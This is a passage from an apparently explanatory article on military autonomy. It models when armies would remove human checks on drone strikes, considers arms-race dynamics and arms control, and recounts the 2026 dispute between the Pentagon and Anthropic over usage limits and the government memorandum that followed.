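With G = 10, S = 4 and H = 12, if only one army removes its checks, it gains 6. If both remove them, each loses 6. Neither can then improve its position by restoring its checks alone, which is why supporters of a treaty want both sides to act together.

In this model, an enemy's decision to remove its checks gives an army a military reason to remove its own only if that decision changes G or S. Otherwise, an army with G below S should keep its checks, and an army with G above S already had reason to remove them. The enemy's decision might raise G if it led to more machine-chosen attacks than human defenders could handle. It might lower S if, as predicted in Small Wars Journal, the first state to make such strikes normal changes what everyone else will tolerate. But a Russian drone that chooses its own target does not leave a Ukrainian pilot with less time to check a different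 one.

G also depends on which check an army removes. An army may recover many attacks by no longer requiring operator consent over a jammed link, but it recovers few by dropping a fixed check that rarely blocks a good attack. In an arms race, armies could therefore remove operator consent but keep the fixed check, if commanders assessed the two separately.

Critics of arms-race reasoning add that it can make a race more likely. If each government loosens its rules because it expects the other to, a rumour could be enough to make both do so. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes killing easier, and so makes it easier to go to war.

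Fujimoto and Benz look to Cold War arms control for a way out. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building larger forces until both found the result unstable and agreed to limit missile defences and warheads. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because the last of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026, and Fujimoto and Benz concede that the time for AI arms control may not have come. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but companies lead in AI, and the technology may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Fujimoto and Benz point to more modest confidence-building measures, in which countries tell each other more about what they are developing without agreeing to limits.

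### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon clashed with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using the models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon demanded permission for all lawful uses.

Anthropic did not rule out fully autonomous weapons permanently. In a public statement that month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to defending democracy and said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. The company doubted the reliability of today's models and objected that proper safeguards for fully autonomous weapons do not yet exist. It offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable.

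The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement and that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal. But he said the department would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. His first point is hard to reconcile with Emil Michael's scenarios of a sleeping base and a 90-second warning, which leave people little chance to be involved.

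By their own statements, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed less about what weapons should do today than about who decides when software is ready. The Pentagon can argue that voters did not choose Anthropic, and that an army cannot rely on a tool if its maker may forbid a use during a war. Anthropic can answer that it knows its models' failings, and that a lawful use may still be unsafe. The law would only weakly limit autonomous weapons, because the directive permits them after a review that the deputy secretary can waive.

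The government blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The June memorandum then directed agencies to ensure that no company can disable military AI, prevent its use or materially change it without the government's approval, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

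The dispute has little direct effect on the drones in Ukraine. They typically use a small network to recognise objects, which a drone maker can train without Anthropic or any other large AI company. A language model is more likely to be used to sort reports and propose targets in the command software that CSIS wants the directive to cover.

The memorandum's clause about suppliers does not rule out confinement either. It prohibits a company from holding the power to stop a military system, but leaves the armed forces free to build in their own limits. A fixed check that the army writes and controls would satisfy the clause, as would operator consent, but a check that only the manufacturer could lift would not.
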